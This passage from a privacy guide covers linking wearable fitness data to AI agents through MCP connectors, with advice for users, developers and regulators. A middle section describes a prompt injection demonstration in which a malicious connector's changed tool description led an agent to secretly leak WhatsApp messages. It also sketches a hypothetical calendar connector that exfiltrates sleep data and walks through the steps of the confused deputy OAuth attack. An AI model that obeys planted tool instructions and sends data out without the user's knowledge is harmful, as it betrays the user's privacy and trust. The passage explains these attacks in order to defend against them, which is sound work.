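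MissingMCP still leaves traces of its users in several places. Its operator can send an analytics company data about each request, labelled with the user's email address, but not the request's contents. An automated script has Claude review errors from the service's logs. Encrypted database backups are kept for seven days, so a deleted user's tokens could remain in them for a week. To remove a user completely, the operator also has to delete that person from the analytics company's system by hand.

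The Whoop design protects data best among the hosted ones. Between FMP and MissingMCP's Garmin service, the one with the official sign-in is probably still the better choice, because the user can revoke its access through Garmin without trusting the operator. Someone with years of location data might reasonably be more concerned about the ten-year copy than the password.

A broker such as AskWearables limits what the AI company sees, but its operator holds the full record. Using a broker instead of the maker's key therefore makes sense for someone who trusts the broker more than the AI company, but not for someone who has never heard of the broker.

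Local software can do part of a broker's job without involving another company. The free server from Marrow Health compares each day with the user's own history and returns phrases such as "well below your normal", though it also sends the numbers. A local connector on Glama computes a workout's statistics from every sample and returns at most 500 points of the series, with no GPS data. Its developer did this mainly to save space in the model's context, but it also exposes less data.

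**How long will the connection last?** Unofficial connectors can stop working suddenly, as Garmin's block on them showed. Official access can end too. Fitbit told developers that its old API would shut down on 30 October 2026, but it gave them a replacement, Google's Health API.

It is also unclear whether someone with Garmin's personal key may send their own workouts to Claude. Garmin offers the key to people who want to "explore, analyze, and build" with their own data, while its rule against passing data to unapproved services is aimed at developers. As worded, Strava's ban on AI use of its API data would include a model running on the user's own laptop.

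### One question, three ways

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a runner's account holds 45 days of four daily measures: hours of sleep, resting heart rate, heart rate variability and steps. She asks an agent, "How did I sleep last week?"

| Method | Calculation | Values the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Full export | 45 days × 4 measures | 180 |
| Scoped query | 7 nights × 1 measure | 7 |
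| Computed answer | The average of the 7 nights | 1 |

With the export, the model has to pick the right seven values out of 180 and average them. Even if it calculates the average correctly, the AI company now has six weeks of her heart data.

With the scoped query, the model receives seven durations:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 h 51 | 7 h 10 | 5 h 40 | 6 h 30 | 7 h 25 | 8 h 05 | 6 h 09 |

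The agent can tell her that she averaged 6 h 50 min of sleep and that Wednesday was short. With the computed answer, it receives only the average, which answers her question but leaves out Wednesday's short night. If she asks why she felt so tired on Thursday, the agent will have to request more data.

The difference is smaller in practice because a useful reply contains more than one number. AskWearables, for example, adds warnings about missing days and often the daily values.

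The seven-night limit holds only if the connector enforces it. OAuth scopes are not enough because, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, a separate scope for each measurement could keep an agent from reading heart rate data but would not limit the dates, level of detail or purpose of its access.

Security specialists recognised this flaw in ordinary software long before AI agents. In 2019 OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for programmers, listed "Excessive Data Exposure" among the main API risks. The term describes an API that returns more data than a program needs and relies on the program to filter out the rest.

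### The other tools in the same chat

Choosing a connector carefully won't help much if another tool in the same chat is malicious. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp connector and a malicious one. The malicious connector had a harmless tool description at installation, but after its second use it switched to one with hidden instructions. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without telling the user or asking for approval.

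A runner could fall for the same trick by installing a free race-calendar connector. Its description might include an instruction to put last week's sleep data in the "notes" field of every calendar search. The model would fetch the data through a legitimate Garmin connector and send it to the calendar's operator.

The NSA advises organisations to group tools by the sensitivity of their data and to keep tools that can access health records separate from the rest. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend that organisations separate agents by function, never give them broad access to sensitive data, and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

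Taken literally, this last recommendation rules out health records. A person can reasonably accept the risk for their own sleep data, but an employer that connects an agent to its staff's watches accepts the risk on their behalf and should follow the recommendation.

The WhatsApp demonstration shows that the attack can work, but it doesn't show that the attack is common. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) reports that data leaks have already happened in systems that use MCP or agents. Nobody seems to have measured how much separating the tools reduces leakage, but an agent can't leak data if it has no way to send it out.

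### Advice for someone with ordinary fitness data

For most people, the likely harms are an embarrassing detail in a message, a breach at one of the companies, or unwanted use of their data for training or advertising. These are worth some effort to avoid, but they aren't a reason to give up a useful coach. A few habits remove much of the risk:

1. **Share fewer categories.** Sleep and activity are enough for most training questions. Leave out location, cycle tracking and medical records unless a question needs them.
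2. **Name a short period.** "My last seven nights" is better than "my sleep". The agent can still fetch more, so check what it fetched if the app shows this.
3. **Choose read-only access.** If a connector can also create workouts or log meals, leave those tools off until you need them.
4. **Use a separate chat for health.** Turn off email, messaging and web browsing in it, because a web address that an agent opens can carry data too. Give the chat its own memory if the app allows it, so that details don't reappear in a letter to a landlord.
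5. **Approve anything that leaves the chat.** "Always allow" is reasonable for a tool that can only read last night's sleep. It is a bad setting for a connector with dozens of tools, or for anything that sends messages.
6. **Turn off model training**, and check the setting again after updates.

Tests support the first two habits best, because agents leaked data more often as researchers gave them more of it. The other habits follow from how the systems work and from official security guidance, and no one has tested them on people who use wearables.

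To end a connection, a user usually has to withdraw permission with the watch maker, ask the connector's operator to delete its copy of the data, and delete the chats and memories at the AI company. At FMP, for example, deleting an account doesn't stop Garmin from sending data, and the user has to stop that in Garmin's settings. Cancelling a subscription doesn't delete the FMP account, and signing in again within about 30 days of a deletion request restores it.

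Anyone who has typed a Garmin password into a hosted service should disconnect from the service, then change the password on Garmin and anywhere else they used it. Disconnecting first matters because a new password makes copies of the old one useless but may not cancel existing tokens.

### Advice for someone whose data could put them in danger

Someone tracking a pregnancy where abortion is illegal or restricted should not connect a wearable to a cloud model, because a court could order the AI company to hand over the chats. Turning off cycle tracking isn't enough, since temperature readings can also hint at a pregnancy.

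The other methods have problems too. Garmin says its personal key covers women's health data and describes no way to exclude it. A hosted broker's operator would hold the records and see the questions.

Safer steps are:

- Keep the dates on paper, or in an app that stores them only on the phone, with cloud backup turned off.
- Withdraw every app's permission with the watch or ring maker, then ask the maker to delete what it holds.
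- Stop wearing a device that uploads temperature, or stop syncing it. An agent that runs on the phone doesn't remove the copy in the maker's cloud.
- If a model would really help, run one on your own device with the internet off, and type in only what it needs.
- Talk to a lawyer before deleting anything if there is already an investigation or a lawsuit, because deleting records could count as destroying evidence.

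Keeping data on the phone may not protect the data of someone hiding from an abusive partner, because the partner may know the phone's passcode or share the fitness account. Location is the most important data to protect in this case. The first steps are to change the account password from a device the partner has never used, turn off route sharing and check who else can sign in.

This advice is cautious because a single disclosure could do much more harm than losing a convenient way to ask questions. It isn't based on evidence of how often such disclosures happen.

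### Advice for the developer of a connector

Developers should send users to the maker's own sign-in page and never ask for a password. If the maker has no official way to connect, developers should tell users plainly that the connector is unofficial and that a password gives access to the whole account.

The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends starting with the smallest useful set of scopes (permissions) and requesting more only when the user tries something that needs them. A developer who doesn't specify scopes may end up with a token for all of them. Anyone who steals that token can reach everything it covers, and every feature stops working if the user revokes it.

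**Code can limit the data a tool returns.** A sleep tool could return seven nights by default, refuse more than 30 without a new approval, and give an average where that answers the question. The right numbers are a matter of judgement. The AskWearables tests support putting the limits in code, where a model can't override them. But the first version of AskWearables also shows that limits can make answers worse, so they should be tested on real questions.

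**Separating read access from write access can help protect the data.** Marrow Health gives agents 13 read-only tools and doesn't list the tools that change records until the user's phone has registered for them. It also issues separate tokens for the phone and the agent, so the user can replace one without affecting the other.

A connection protects data better if its tokens expire. According to the NSA, MCP's core specification doesn't require this, so developers decide whether to do it. MissingMCP makes users sign in again after 90 days by default. Cutting off connections after a month without use would protect people who tried one and forgot about it.

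**Check who is asking.** Hosted connectors are open to an attack that Model Context Protocol calls the confused deputy problem:

1. A user connects Claude to a hosted connector and approves access on the watch maker's page. The maker's site leaves a cookie in the browser, recording that the user approved this connector.
2. An attacker registers their own program with the same connector and sends the user a link.
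3. The user clicks it. The maker's site finds the cookie and skips the approval page.
4. The connector sends a sign-in code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can read the user's records.

To prevent this, the connector has to show its own approval page for each new program before it sends the user to the watch maker. The page should name the program, list the data it wants and show the address that will receive the code. A server must also reject any token that wasn't issued for it.

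**A connector should ask for consent again when its abilities change.** The NSA warns that a connector can often gain new abilities without the user's approval or knowledge. Trent's 22 new Garmin tools were added this way. A short message saying that the connector could now read meals, with the new tool switched off until the user agreed, would have fixed the problem.

**Planning for deletion.** Health data should stay out of logs, crash reports and analytics. Backups are harder because old ones still contain a deleted user's data. Kodathala and colleagues encrypt each user's receipts with a separate key and destroy that key when the user leaves, which makes the contents unreadable. A connector could protect its stored tokens the same way, as long as it kept the keys out of the backups.

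Developers of local connectors have less data to store, but users have to run the developers' code on their own computers. The Model Context Protocol requires applications that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. It also recommends running the connector in a sandbox with access to as little of the computer as possible.

### Advice for device makers and regulators

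A wearable maker that wants to protect its customers should keep offering individuals an official way to connect, such as Garmin's personal key. Users would be even better protected if they could limit a key to sleep data or the last 30 days of data, or have it expire after three months, because a thief could then take much less.

Makers such as Garmin or Oura could also answer simple questions themselves, for example through an API request that returns only a week's average sleep. They already have the data and the code to average it, so no new company would need a copy. Agents would still need daily values for some questions, but a connector's developer would no longer have to fetch seven nights of data to report one average.

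Each maker should have a page that lists every connected program, when it last fetched data and which kinds, with a button to disconnect it. When a user disconnects a program, the maker could notify its operator. MissingMCP can detect this only from a failed renewal, and only if its operator has written code to check for one.

The most useful step for regulators would be to require companies to publish how long they keep health data and who can read it, since users can't compare services without that information. US regulators could also clarify whether the breach rule covers a hobbyist who runs a hosted connector without a company.

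Regulators should act on exposure as well as leakage. The GDPR already limits exposure and Washington's law comes close, so regulators there mainly need to enforce the law.

But if a maker or regulator sets approval rules that only large companies can meet, some people will go back to typing their passwords into unofficial services. Conditions that a careful hobbyist can meet, such as read-only access, expiring tokens and no stored records, would probably protect more people than a long application form. No one has measured how many users would switch in either direction, so a maker or regulator that tightens its rules should check what users do next.
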